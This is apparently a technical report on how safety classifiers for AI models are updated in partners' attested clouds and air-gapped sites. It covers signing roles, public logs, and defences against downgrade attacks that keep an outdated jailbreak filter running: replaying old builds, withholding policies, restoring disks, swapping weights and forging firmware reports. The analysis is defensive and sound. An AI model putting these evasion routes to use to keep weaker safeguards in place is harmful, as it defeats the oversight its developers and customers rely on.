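| Sign | Whoever holds a signing key that the policy accepts | The same key holder |
| Publish reference values | Whoever runs the Verifier's store of values | The same party, by refusing or being slow |
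| Approve | Whoever writes the appraisal and key-release policies | Anyone whose consent those policies require |
| Deliver | The partner, which runs the storage and the network | The partner |
| Restart or reload | The partner | The partner, the key service by withholding the key, and the customer by sending no data |

Outsiders can check only part of the build. They can rebuild the code around the classifier from source and compare hashes, but they cannot reproduce the classifier's weights without the developer's training data, and even with it a second training run would probably give slightly different weights. For the weights, they have to rely on the developer's records. In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans to require provenance metadata, which records a package's origin, for its software. It also planned to require more than one person's authorisation for access to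 model weights.

Under a minimum-version rule, the Verifier accepts a signed build without a new reference value. Otherwise somebody has to enter the value. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* gives this job to a "key-release authority", which owns the reference values, the Verifier's policy and the key store's settings, and by default has no control over the machines. But NVIDIA also says the model provider owns the key-release policy. Presumably the provider decides the conditions and the authority enters them, so a contract should state how quickly the authority must act on the provider's instructions.

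The partner then delivers the package, which it can delay but cannot alter without breaking the signature. If a careless loader checks a file's hash and then asks another program to open the file by name, the partner can also swap the file between the two steps. Li and colleagues compared this method with a loader that hashes the bytes in memory and passes those same bytes to the model software. Swapping the file does not affect their loader. A read-only machine image also prevents the swap, but a classifier that arrives later as a data file is outside the image and needs the safer loader.

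The partner controls approval and delivery, whatever the parties agree about signatures. Holders of signing keys can block an update, but they cannot make anyone install it. The developer's only technical leverage is that it can withhold the model's decryption key when a lease expires or the system next restarts.

### Three ways to divide the authority

In the simplest arrangement, the developer signs every build and writes the policy. NVIDIA's architecture is close to this, since the model owner defines the approved measurements and the conditions for releasing the key. Its list of roles has no separate entry for safety classifiers, but they would be part of the machine image's contents, which are the model provider's responsibility. NVIDIA describes two reference implementations, one built from open-source components and one based on Red Hat's products, so the components for this arrangement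 exist, but neither description shows a developer replacing a classifier on a partner's machines.

The developer can approve build 42 on the day it is ready and refuse build 41 at any time, with little say from the hospitals. Under NVIDIA's scheme, the parties agree beforehand on signed software, network paths, logging rules and the key-release policy, usually without reading each other's source code. NVIDIA suggests source review, an outside audit or evidence of reproducible builds for high-assurance sites, especially where the code handles customer data. The hospitals have good reason to ask for the same assurances, because a classifier reads every prompt.

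The partner could hold the authority instead. It knows when its firmware changes and when its machines are idle, so it could add build 42 to the list just before installing it and avoid the mismatches that stop a model from loading. But it hears customers' complaints about false positives, which gives it a motive to keep build 41. Control of the key-release policy would also give the partner access to the developer's weights, and NVIDIA's architecture does not protect against a compromised key-release administrator.

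Cohere offers a version of this arrangement in Model Vault Encrypted, where it both builds the software and runs the service. An automated pipeline produces the machine image and registers its measurements, Intel's verification service compares the attestation evidence with those measurements, and the customer's client checks the result. Cohere lists itself and the cloud provider among the parties that customers do not have to trust. It can say this because the container images and their policy are open source and the build is reproducible, so outsiders can look for anything that does not belong. Some firmware from the hardware and cloud vendors remains closed source.

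Cohere documents this as a product, while NVIDIA's architecture is a design for others to follow. Cohere's product protects customers from the operator but does not help a separate developer who worries that the filter is out of date. In Cohere's security model, the model provider is only the supplier of the weights and another party that must not see the prompts.

The developer and the customer could also both have to approve. Li and colleagues built a small system of this kind, in which the owner of a private adapter and the client each hold something the service needs. The owner holds the decryption key and the client holds the input. Each applies its own test before releasing its secret:

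release if and only if the report is genuine, and the platform is acceptable, and the software is approved, and the report belongs to this connection

To meet the last condition, the hardware's report includes a hash of a fresh random challenge, the party's role and the public key of the connection in use. An operator therefore cannot forward a genuine report from one machine and collect the secret on another. Either party can block the service by withholding its secret, and neither needs to see the other's decision.

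The researchers ran the system on Intel TDX hardware. They started it three times normally and twice with tampered software or start-up settings, and both parties' checks rejected the tampered starts before releasing anything. Across 400 dialogues, the protected service produced the same text as the model running directly on the same machine, and its replies took about 1 percent longer. The model had only 0.6 billion parameters, ran on a CPU, and extracted details from conversations about hotels and restaurants. The test included no safety classifier. The software accepts one fixed model, so an update requires a new image that both parties must approve.

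Two separate approvals can deadlock. If D is the set of builds that the developer accepts and C the set that the customer accepts, then:

builds that can run = D ∩ C

At the start, D and C both contain only build 41. The developer adds build 42 to D, but that build can't run until the customer finishes its review and adds it to C. If the developer removes build 41 from D before then, no build is in both sets and the service stops. If it waits, the jailbreak keeps working throughout the review.

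| Who sets the policy | When build 42 can start | Who can keep build 41 approved | Closest documented design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The day the developer signs it | The developer | NVIDIA's reference architecture |
| Partner | When the partner finishes its tests | The partner | Cohere's service, with public checks on the operator |
| Developer and customer | When the slower of the two approves | Neither without the other | Li and colleagues' research prototype |

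An emergency rule would reduce the delay in the last arrangement. The customer could agree in advance that the developer may tighten thresholds without asking, within a set limit and for no more than, say, 14 days. Build 41 would then run with stricter thresholds against the jailbreak while the hospitals reviewed build 42, but it would also refuse more requests during those two weeks. None of the three designs includes such a rule.

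### Splitting up the signing key

The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification that grew out of academic research published in 2010, limits the damage from a stolen signing key by giving separate keys to four roles:

- Root lists the keys for every role and the number of signatures each role needs. Its holders keep their keys offline and rarely use them.
- Targets lists the files that a machine may install, with their hashes and lengths. For safeguard builds, the developer's release team would hold these keys.
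- Snapshot lists the current version of each targets file, so that a machine cannot combine a new list for the prompt classifier with an old one for the reply classifier.
- Timestamp identifies the newest snapshot. Its file expires quickly, often within days, and a server signs a fresh one automatically.

A loader that followed TUF would start with a trusted root file from its measured image. It would fetch any newer root files in order, then the timestamp, snapshot and targets files, checking signatures, version numbers and expiry dates as it went. Finally, it would download build 42 and compare its hash with the one in the targets file. Each new root file needs enough signatures under both the old keys and the new ones, so the developer can replace a stolen key without changing the loader's image. If the loader's code contained a single fixed key, replacing that key would require a new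 image.

An attacker who steals the keys of a single role other than root gains little. With the timestamp key alone, the attacker can keep presenting an old snapshot but cannot add a file. The targets keys alone are not enough to install a malicious classifier, because the snapshot and timestamp must also point to the new list. The root keys would be enough, so their holders keep them offline.

Each role can also require several signatures. Suppose a thief has a 1 percent chance of stealing any given key, each signer has a 10 percent chance of being unreachable in an emergency, and all these events are independent.

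| Signatures needed | Thief gets enough keys | Too few signers available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.9% |

Requiring both of two signatures makes theft much harder but nearly doubles the chance of a delay. Schemes with a spare signer or two, such as 2 of 3 and 3 of 5, make both theft and delay less likely than a single key does. The benefit is smaller when keys are kept in the same office, because they do not fail independently.

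A plain threshold scheme accepts any combination of keys that reaches the required number, regardless of who owns them. If the developer holds three keys in a 3-of-5 scheme, it can release a build without the customer. To enforce joint approval, the loader has to require signatures from each organisation's own set, such as two of the developer's three and two of the customer's three. If each signer is independently unavailable 10 percent of the time, at least one organisation would be short of signers about 5.5 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent if each had a single key.

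TUF is designed for a client that wants the update and an attacker between it and the server. In a partner's cloud, the partner controls the client's machine and may prefer to stay on build 41. It can hide build 42 by serving last month's files until their timestamp expires, after which the loader will reject them. An ordinary TUF client would then keep running the build it has, so the developer would have to write the loader to stop answering requests. The partner could also restore an old copy of the disk to erase the loader's record of the version numbers it has seen. No AI developer appears to have described using TUF for safeguard builds.

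### Public logs of approved builds

A signature shows who approved a build, but not whether every customer received the same one. Apple addresses this in Private Cloud Compute, a service it announced in 2024 for AI requests too large for an iPhone to handle. Apple enters the measurements of each production release in a public, append-only log, and the phone encrypts a request only for servers whose attested measurements appear there. To run a special build against one person, Apple would have to enter that build's measurements in the log, where anyone could notice them.

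Such logs usually use a Merkle tree. The server hashes the log's entries, then hashes the results in pairs until a single root hash remains. To prove that one entry among a million is in the log, the server sends 20 other hashes, or 640 bytes if each is 32 bytes long. The client combines them with the entry's own hash and checks that the result matches the published root. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's. The log's owner could still show different roots to different customers, so customers or independent witnesses have to compare the roots they receive.

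Apple also promised to publish the software images themselves within 90 days of logging them. That would be slow for classifiers, since Anthropic shipped three revisions in the twelve weeks after Fable 5's launch. At the end of 2025, outsiders could not fully rebuild Apple's images from source, so they could use the log to identify each program but not to confirm which source code it came from. Meta's comparable service for WhatsApp had the same weakness, which Trail of Bits auditors rated high severity because changing one instruction could be enough to insert a backdoor.

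Publishing a classifier is harder to justify. Cryptographers expect a good cipher to stay secure when the attacker knows everything except the key, but a classifier gets weaker once attackers can test jailbreaks on their own copy. Cohere's approach of publishing every container image is therefore better suited to the software that runs the model than to a classifier.

A developer could publish the loader and the surrounding code, encrypt the classifier's weights, and put only their hash in the log. Customers could then confirm that they all have the same build and that nobody has quietly replaced it. However, a hash can reveal the contents of a small file. If a file contains only a threshold between 0 and 1 to three decimal places, an attacker can hash all 1,001 possibilities and see which one matches the log. Adding a long random value to the file before hashing prevents this.

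Outsiders would still not know what the hidden weights block. An auditor whom both sides trust could test the weights under a confidentiality agreement and sign the log entry. A new entry, like a published version floor, would also give outsiders reason to suspect that the developer had fixed a weakness, so the developer might log a routine build every week to make urgent ones less conspicuous.

### Updates that harm the customer

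The developer and the partner worry about outdated classifiers, but a customer also has to worry that a new one could be malicious. NVIDIA says its architecture does not stop a malicious machine image supplied by the model provider. Attestation would not catch a classifier that copies prompts, because the classifier would be approved software. The customer can block the machine's outgoing connections, but cannot see what the image sends over a permitted connection if the image encrypts it.

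The harm a malicious update can do depends on what it can change. If the update contains only numbers, such as model weights, and fixed code uses them to score each reply and allow or block it, the update can make the classifier block too much or too little but can't send prompts anywhere. An update that contains new code could do almost anything. A customer could reasonably accept numerical updates automatically and insist on reviewing code. Most jailbreak fixes would then go through on the day of release, provided the loader's file format can't carry hidden code.

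Li and colleagues set a similar limit. Their adapter's owner may supply the key, but the finished service has no command for switching the adapter off or changing its strength, because the client approved a service that uses it. Their method also covers the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model to process. Changing the tokenizer can alter the model's input even if the weights stay the same, and this would also apply to a classifier.

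A numerical update can still do targeted harm. A developer could send the hospitals a filter that refuses their research questions, or one that blocks everything just before a contract negotiation. A government could also order the developer to send such a filter. If Fable 5 had been running in a partner's cloud abroad in June 2026, Anthropic could have used a filter update to comply with the US export controls. Requiring the customer's approval would have let the customer block it, but Anthropic could still have refused to renew the key.

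A public log makes it easier to spot a build that only one customer receives. It does not help if every customer receives the harmful build, or if one build contains a rule that applies only to certain users. The customer has to test for those cases.

Each update requires new testing, because earlier evaluations describe a system that is no longer in use. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that a safety claim is useful only if later readers can work out which system it was about. They note that providers change parts of a system, including misuse classifiers, without changing the model's public name. They collected 69,600 observations of an identifier that OpenAI attaches to its replies, covering six model names over two months. None of the names, including those with a fixed date, referred to one configuration consistently enough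 to identify the system.

Attestation is one proposed remedy. In an attested deployment, the customer can record the measurements beside its test results and know later exactly what it tested. It would still need to test each new build, since results for build 41 do not show how build 42 behaves. If the hospitals' regulator approved the service based on those results, a fix that takes effect within hours could put the hospitals outside the terms of that approval.

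The customer can limit the work by keeping a set of its own harmless exchanges and running each new classifier over them. If none of n exchanges triggers a refusal, the customer can be 95 percent confident that the true refusal rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 0.05 percent, the rate Cunningham and colleagues measured for their final system, takes about 6,000 exchanges. An external classifier can score stored text without the main model generating anything, so this might take hours, compared with a month in shadow mode. A probe needs the main model's activations, so the main model would have to read each exchange again. The test covers only requests like those in the set, and it does not check whether the new filter stops the jailbreak.

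### What Anthropic has promised for models hosted by others

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, required the company to document how models that needed the stronger "ASL-3" protections would meet the policy's criteria "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". One criterion was rapid remediation, under which Anthropic had to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks promptly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in an adversary's ability to cause catastrophic harm. Read together, the two provisions required Anthropic to explain how a fix would reach a partner's machines in time, though they set no deadline. The policy repeated the clause on partners' environments in its rules for protecting weights from theft.

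The clause is missing from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February, and its notes on later revisions do not mention third-party environments, so the clause probably disappeared in the rewrite. The company gives no specific reason, but says it found lists of required controls "overly rigid" for future models and now prefers to focus on the argument a developer should make about risk.

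Some of the 2026 commitments may still cover hosted models. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. A partner running build 41 might meet that standard without the latest fix, because the standard sets a level of robustness and no minimum version. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months describing the safeguards on each model the report covers. An officer still reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.

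Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, updated on 23 July 2026, says the company regularly updates its classifiers in response to how people use its models. Anthropic sells those models directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and at least one safeguard differs between these routes. On its own services, Anthropic compares uploaded images with known child sexual abuse material, while its partners "maintain their own screening and detection systems". But Help Net Security reports that Anthropic planned equivalent controls for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, whether customers buy directly or through a cloud partner.

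The 2024 plans listed the difficulty of keeping platforms consistent as a subject for further research. They also included a stopgap for jailbreaks that Anthropic could not patch at once: changing the model's prompting to reinforce its safety rules. On a partner's attested machines, the developer could use that stopgap quickly only if it could also update the model's instructions without a new image.

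## Downgrade attacks that keep an older filter in service

A downgrade attack makes a system run, or keep running, an older and weaker version that was once approved. Here the attacker is the operator or someone who controls the operator's machines. They may want build 41 because a published jailbreak still works on it, or because build 42 refuses too many harmless requests.

An attacker who keeps an older filter in service usually doesn't need to forge anything. The older build has a genuine signature, the loader has passed review, and the files on the disk are authentic. Signatures and hashes detect alteration, so they can't catch this attack on their own. The system also has to verify that the filter is current, a property security engineers call freshness.

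An operator can restart the old build, block delivery of the new minimum version requirement, restore a disk snapshot from before the update, load old classifier weights into approved software, or misreport the underlying platform's version.

### Starting an old signed build again

The signature on build 41 stays valid after build 42 comes out, so an operator who keeps a copy can try to start it at any time. Setting the Verifier's minimum security version number (SVN) to 8 stops this, because build 41 has SVN 7. Systems that check whether a build is genuine but not whether it is still acceptable are vulnerable to this attack.

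WhatsApp's message summariser runs a summarising model and an "Output Guard" model, which checks whether the summaries comply with Meta's standards, in separate TEEs. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli et al., 2025) describes the security company NCC Group's review of the service for Meta before its public launch. The review found that the service used a public log to confirm that Meta had published a software image, but did not check that the proof from the log was recent. An attacker could have kept using any old image with known vulnerabilities indefinitely.

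An append-only log never drops an entry, so it can prove that Meta once published an image but not that Meta still approves it. The auditors raised this as a privacy problem because a flawed old image might leak messages, but the same gap would presumably have let an operator bring back an older guard model. Meta has since addressed the finding.

The machine itself could also enforce the rule by remembering which versions it has installed. Wilde, Briongos and colleagues (2026), in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments*, require this of Keyfort, their research toolkit for TEEs in cars and small devices. Once a machine installs version v of a program, it must reject every version below v. For classifiers, v should be the SVN. The machine also needs memory that the operator cannot reset to an earlier state, which is harder to provide than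 the version check.

### Withholding the new floor

Raising the minimum filter version to 8 has no effect at a site where the policy still sets it at 7. An operator who controls the network can block the policy update, and at the site a blocked update looks the same as a month in which the developer changed nothing. The site then enforces a policy that is authentic but out of date.

If the developer runs the Verifier, the operator cannot block a new minimum-version requirement from reaching it. The operator can only stop attesting, and then the lease runs out. The risk is greater if the site runs its own Verifier or if the minimum is part of the client's code. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of Meta's service, after which the WhatsApp app began enforcing minimum firmware versions written into its source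 code. Changing a minimum therefore requires an app update. That works for WhatsApp because users want to protect their own messages, but an operator who preferred the old minimum could choose not to update.

The defence is a policy that expires, which is also how The Update Framework prevents a server from presenting old files forever. If the developer issues a policy at time T and it lasts for E, the loader or Verifier applies this test:

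use the policy only if the signature is valid and the time is before T + E

Suppose policies last seven days and the developer issues a new one every day. An operator who starts blocking new policies just before the floor rises can keep using the last old one for up to seven days. The same policy lifetime lets the site keep running through any honest network fault of up to six days. The earlier formula for how long build 41 can survive was P + L + D, and a hostile operator can stretch the refresh interval P to the full life of the policy. At the site with short delays, which normally fetches its policy every hour, the longest survival would rise from 7.5 hours to 7 days and 6.5 hours. Shorter-lived policies would reduce this window, but the site could then survive only shorter network faults.

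Expiry requires a clock that the operator cannot set, and a virtual machine normally gets its time from the operator's hypervisor. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), in its revision of October 2026, describes a replacement already in use. AMD's SEV-SNP gives each protected machine a counter of elapsed time that the hypervisor cannot influence. When the machine starts, it obtains an authenticated timestamp over Network Time Security, a protocol that lets a client check who sent the time. From then on:

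current time = timestamp at start + time elapsed since

Meta uses this clock to enforce expiry dates and revocations for its software.

The operator can still delay the timestamp in transit. Clock software normally assumes that the request and the reply took equally long, so its error can be as much as half the round trip. If the loader rejects any reply that takes more than ten seconds, the clock is off by at most five seconds, which hardly matters for a seven-day policy. The loader must still trust the time server and AMD's counter.

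### Restoring saved state from before the update

A protected machine has to keep a few facts across restarts, such as the last version floor it received and the build it loaded, and it saves them on a disk that the operator owns. Encryption stops the operator from reading or editing the file, but the operator can copy the whole disk on Monday and restore the copy on Friday. The restored file decrypts correctly and its signature passes, but the machine has no record that the floor rose on Wednesday.

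Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, use the name state continuity for the guarantee that fails here, which is that saved state only ever moves forward. The usual way to enforce it is a monotonic counter, a number in trusted hardware that software can raise but nobody can lower. The machine hashes all its saved state into a single digest and signs the digest together with the counter's value c:

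seal = sign(hash(state digest, c))

When the machine reads its saved state back, it checks the signature and accepts the state only if the counter value in the seal equals the counter's present value. Suppose the machine sealed a version floor of 7 when the counter stood at 12. When the floor rises to 8, the machine seals the new state at 13. A disk copy made before the change has a seal for 12, so the machine refuses it.

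The processors most likely to run these deployments have no such counter. Burke and colleagues note that Intel's first SGX chips included trusted counters but that TDX and AMD's SEV do not. *CVM-Store* (2026), a design for protected storage, relies on an outside trusted party. The counter can instead be in a TPM, a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant key-storage device), or a remote service. If it is in a TPM in the operator's own server, the software must ensure that it always uses the same TPM, because otherwise the operator could substitute one whose counter still reads 12.

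*Chimera* (2026), a paper on agreement between protected machines, reports that hardware counters typically take tens of milliseconds to read or write and wear out after a limited number of writes. These limits are a serious problem for a database that saves its state thousands of times a second. They should matter much less for a classifier, whose minimum allowed version might change a few times a year.

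Crashes make rollbacks harder to detect, because saving the state and raising the counter are separate operations and the power can fail between them. After the restart, the saved state and the counter disagree, and as *Chimera* points out, the machine cannot tell whether an innocent crash or a deliberate rollback caused the mismatch. If it always refuses to continue, a power cut can take the model out of service. If it tolerates a small mismatch, an operator who can crash the machine at will can time a crash to produce one. Burke and colleagues therefore raise the counter by two after every crash, a technique from an earlier system called Ariadne. Any half-finished state that the attacker prepared for c + 1 never becomes valid, because the counter skips that value.

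Storage systems also delay counter updates to save time. *CVM-Store* groups writes into epochs, and the host can always roll the machine back to the last epoch that the trusted party has confirmed. A crash loses at most one epoch in the stricter mode and up to two in the faster mode. When storing a version floor, the software should use the stricter mode and treat the new value as installed only after the confirmation arrives.

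Counters can also fail when a cloud moves a running program to another server. According to *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025), counters alone cannot prevent rollback if they stay on the old hardware. The paper's design, TALOS, moves the counter value with the program's state and terminates the program if the destination does not load the value correctly.

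#### Keeping the floor on several machines

A group of machines can take the place of a hardware counter. Suppose n attested machines store the floor. A change counts as complete once w of them have recorded it, and a machine that restarts asks r of them and takes the highest answer. The two groups share at least:

overlap = w + r − n

With five machines and w = r = 4, every read and write quorum share at least three machines. To hide the new floor, an operator would have to erase it from all three. An operator who owns all five can shut them down together and restart them from Monday's disks, so at least three have to be outside the operator's control. Five machines in one partner's data centre therefore give little protection against that partner, although they would protect against a thief who controls one or two. If the machines keep the floor only in memory, a power cut that restarts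 all of them also erases it.

#### A Verifier that remembers

In a connected partner cloud, it is simpler for the developer's Verifier to do the remembering. It records H, the highest SVN that a machine has ever reported, and adds it to the ordinary floor F:

accept if and only if v ≥ F and v ≥ H

If F is 8, H gives no extra protection against build 41. H helps when the Verifier's policy is outdated, because a machine that has reported SVN 8 cannot go back to SVN 7 even if F is still 7.

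The developer has to decide whether H covers the history of the whole site or of a single machine. If it covers the site, the first machine to install build 42 disqualifies every machine still on build 41, so the operator cannot upgrade in stages. If it covers a single machine, the operator can bring in a server that has never reported anything and start build 41 there. A reasonable compromise might be to keep a separate H for each machine during an upgrade, then apply the highest value to the whole site after a deadline. The Verifier's database also needs protection against rollback, since restoring last month's backup would erase the history recorded since then. None of these measures help if the operator runs the Verifier.

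### Rebound and authorised rollbacks

A counter treats every return to an older state as an attack, but an operator has good reason to go back if build 43 crashes under load. Burke and colleagues built Rebound to allow authorised rollbacks and block the rest.

All changes go through a reference monitor, a trusted service that runs in isolation from the application. The monitor keeps three append-only records: a catalogue of every version with its hash, a registry of named snapshots, and an audit log of who changed what and why. Each record has its own Merkle root, and the monitor combines them:

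R = hash(catalogue root, registry root, log root)

It then seals R with the monotonic counter. To return from build 43 to build 42, the monitor adds a new entry that points to build 42's files, notes where they came from, and raises the counter. A rollback therefore also advances the recorded state, and an auditor can see that it happened.

An administrator can also permanently block an old version by marking it with a tombstone. If build 41 has a tombstone, the monitor will not restore it. A tombstone blocks only the build it marks, whereas a floor excludes every build below it.

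Sealing all three records together prevents a subtler attack. An administrator who wants to return to a safe release consults the list of snapshots, which is on the operator's disk. The operator could supply last year's list, with its genuine seal, in which build 41 still looks eligible. Rebound rejects that list because it doesn't match the newest R.

Burke and colleagues measured Rebound's overhead by adding it to automated pipelines that build and install software on AWS machines with SEV-SNP, running each test ten times.

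| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Building and installing a ten-line program or llama2.c, a small AI inference engine | Less than 1 second added |
| Building and installing SQLite, a database of about 300,000 lines | 230 seconds instead of 220 |
| Rolling back any of the three | Less than 1 second added to about 20 |
| Changing one object after 100 releases of 25 objects each | 0.5 to 1 second |
| Looking up a version after 100 such releases | Less than 13 milliseconds |

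Without any history, a state update took up to 400 milliseconds per object, about ten times as long as in Nimble, an earlier system that does not support rollbacks. Burke and colleagues attribute much of this to the software library they used. For a filter that changes a few times a quarter, even the slowest of these updates would take negligible time compared with the weeks of retraining. The tests did not include a safety classifier, whose weights may be much larger than the files in these releases and take longer to hash.

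Rebound does not stop an insider who has permission to roll back. They can order a rollback to any version that has no tombstone, although they cannot hide it. Burke and colleagues suggest requiring multiple approvals for destructive commands, such as two out of three, but leave that to future work. In a partner's cloud, the parties would have to agree on who holds these permissions before the design was of much use. If the operator alone could authorise rollbacks, Rebound would carry out the downgrade and record it.

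### Old classifier weights in an approved environment

An operator can also keep the approved software and change only the classifier file it loads. If the measurement covers the loader but not that file, the attestation report is the same for build 41's weights as for build 42's, so it confirms the environment but not which filter is running.

Trail of Bits found a related fault in Meta's service. The system read a configuration file after the hardware had taken its measurement, so a malicious insider could have used the file to load hostile code while attestation still passed. Meta now restricts what the settings may contain. This kind of check would not catch build 41's weights, which are in the right format and have a valid signature, so the system also has to check their version.

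The signed manifest described earlier does this if it contains the SVN and the loader records the SVN in the evidence. The loader has to read the SVN from the signed manifest, not from a settings file that the operator can edit.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) takes a stricter approach for AI agents. A wrapper program contains the guardrail and its configuration, so the hardware measures all three together. All of the agent's inputs and outputs pass through the wrapper. With each reply, the user receives a fresh attestation document that covers the measurement and a hash of the prompt and the reply. An older guardrail would produce a different measurement, and an operator could not reuse the proof for another conversation.

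This restores exact matching and its drawback. The guardrail is also public in this design. The proof goes to the user, so a developer who suspects the hospital would instead have to rely on the evidence the machine sends when it renews its lease.

If the classifier runs in its own virtual machine, as Meta's guard model does, the software that calls it has to enforce the minimum version when it connects. Otherwise the main model's machine could pass every check at the Verifier while sending its replies to an outdated filter.

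### A platform that misreports its own version

Floors and expiring policies only work if attestation reports are accurate, and the firmware that produces the reports can itself be downgraded. An operator could run old firmware with a known flaw and claim to run the latest. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's client accepted the patch level stated in the report without checking it against AMD's certificate, so compromised firmware could have reported any level. The client now takes the level from the certificate, which AMD signs.

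A report can also be accurate but out of date. The same audit found that the server's reports contained no random value from the client, so someone who compromised a protected machine once could have replayed its report indefinitely. Meta fixed this by including a random value from the current connection in each report.

#### The result on AMD's Milan processors

Checking the certificate works only if compromised old firmware cannot obtain the signing key for a newer version, so AMD binds each signing key to the firmware version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) tested this protection on AMD's EPYC 7413, a server processor from Milan, the first generation to support SEV-SNP.

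The protection failed when researchers, starting from a vulnerable older firmware version and using only software, recovered the root secret from which the chip derives the keys for all versions. Anyone with that secret can sign a report for any firmware version, and the report will verify against AMD's certificate. Researchers had already obtained the secret from several generations of AMD chips by disturbing the processor's power supply, but AMD's security model excludes physical attacks and covers software-only ones.

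Shen and Qin told AMD in January 2026 how they had run their own code on the chip's Secure Processor, and in April how they had extracted the secret. They say AMD replied to the second report on 29 April that it did not think any action was necessary, because an attacker would first need the technique in the first report, which exploits a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, describes that technique as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021, and states that it does not work on firmware from release MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards.

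This reply is reassuring only about servers that stay on current firmware. The operator chooses which firmware a server starts, and version-bound keys exist to protect customers when the operator chooses badly. Shen and Qin point out that the chip's built-in start-up code cannot change and has no rollback protection of its own. An operator could therefore go back to the old firmware, extract the secret and sign reports that list a newer version. A Verifier could not tell that server from one that had always been up to date.

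The experiment covers one processor model, and Shen and Qin limit their conclusion to the Milan generation. They also cite TEE.fail, a physical attack on the memory bus that extracted a key that Intel TDX attestation depends on. An operator has physical access to its own servers, so a developer cannot dismiss such attacks as easily as chip makers do.

Some of the remedies Shen and Qin propose would require changes to the hardware or the built-in start-up code, so they would mainly help future chips. They also suggest deriving the signing key from the firmware's contents as well as its security version number (SVN), so that altered firmware would get the wrong key. AMD could then no longer publish several releases under one SVN. Exact matching removes the same flexibility for classifiers.

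For now, a cautious Verifier could refuse Milan processors, but some partners would then have to replace their servers. It could instead accept only particular chips. Meta has published a list of the machines authorised to run its service, which makes it harder for an outsider to impersonate one. Such a list would not protect a developer from a partner, because the partner would own the chips on it.

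A forged report would also do more damage than an old filter. An operator who could forge one would have little need for build 41, because they could use the forged report to make the key service send the weights key to a machine without protected memory. There they could copy the model and run it without any classifier.

### Documented cases and remaining trust

The closest publicly documented case to a downgrade of an AI safety filter on an attested system is the gap that Bakos Lang and colleagues found in WhatsApp's summariser. They found it mainly by reading source code before launch, and Meta closed it, so the case shows that a well-funded team can make this mistake, but not that anyone exploited it. Shen and Qin obtained their result in a laboratory, without involving an AI service. Neither work establishes whether a real operator has ever kept an old filter in service this way. An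 operator who had done so would have no reason to announce it, and the developer might see only valid reports.

| Attack | Guarantee that fails | Defence | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting an old signed build again | Only builds that are still acceptable can start | A version floor at a remote Verifier, and a check that any log proof is recent | Whoever sets the floor and runs the Verifier |
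| Withholding the new policy | The policy in use is the latest one | A policy that expires, and a clock that the operator cannot set | The time server and the maker of the chip's clock |
| Restoring saved state from before the update | Saved state only moves forward | A monotonic counter, copies on several machines, or a Verifier that remembers the highest SVN | The counter's maker or host, enough machines outside the operator's control, or whoever runs the Verifier |
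| Loading old weights into an approved environment | The evidence identifies the classifier as well as the software around it | A measured package that includes the classifier, or a signed manifest with an SVN that the loader records | Whoever writes and reviews the wrapper or loader |
| Misreporting the platform's version | The report reflects the firmware that is running | A version taken from the vendor's certificate, a fresh random value in each report, and refusal of processor lines with exposed secrets | The chip vendor |

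## Sovereign and disconnected deployments

The defences against an outdated filter mostly depend on something the operator does not control, such as the developer's Verifier or a time server on the internet. A sovereign deployment may have neither. A defence ministry that runs a licensed model on a classified network is both operator and customer, and it has deliberately disconnected the network. Unlike most hospital groups, it also worries that a foreign company might be able to stop its systems during a war.

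### Attestation on a closed network

Attestation still works without an outside connection, but the Verifier has to be a machine in the ministry's own data centre. Staff have to bring in all the data it uses on physical media, including the reference values, the appraisal policy, and the chip vendor's certificates and revocation lists.

The key that decrypts the weights also has to be on site. The developer could put this key in a hardware security module that releases it only to machines that pass attestation and accepts policy changes only with the developer's signature. The ministry then could not edit the policy to readmit a withdrawn build, but it could put off installing a new policy indefinitely.

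An expiry date in the policy would limit that delay if the site had a clock the ministry could not set. Meta's clock for WhatsApp needs a timestamp from outside, and on a closed network the ministry would run the time server. The module could reject any time earlier than the issue date of the newest policy it has accepted, but the ministry could still hold the clock at that date, and the policy would never expire. The module therefore needs its own battery-powered clock, and both sides have to trust whoever made it.

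A state can also attack the hardware in ways few companies would attempt. It owns the servers, and it may employ people who can extract a chip's secrets in a laboratory. Attestation there is more useful for catching a careless administrator or a unit acting without authority than for restraining the government itself.

Cloud companies already sell platforms for closed sites. Google Distributed Cloud has an air-gapped version that runs with no link to Google or the internet, and Microsoft's Azure Local can run disconnected. Somebody has to carry any new filter into such a site as a package. The version floors described earlier for Azure and Confidential Space rely on attestation services that the vendors run, so a closed site would need a local replacement for those services.

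### Carrying an update in by hand

An offline update bundle is a signed package containing everything that a connected site would fetch for itself. For build 42 it would hold the classifier files, the signed manifest with SVN 8, reference values for any code that changed, the vendor's current certificates, and a policy with the new floor, an issue date and an expiry date. No AI developer appears to have published such a format for its classifiers, but the procedure would probably run like this:

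1. The developer signs the bundle and sends its hash to the ministry by a separate route.
2. The ministry's staff scan the bundle and carry it across to the closed network.
3. Engineers install it on a test machine and run their own harmless and hostile prompts through it.
4. The official who answers for the system's security accepts the change. Governments normally require formal approval, or accreditation, before a system may handle classified data, and a significant change can reopen the decision.
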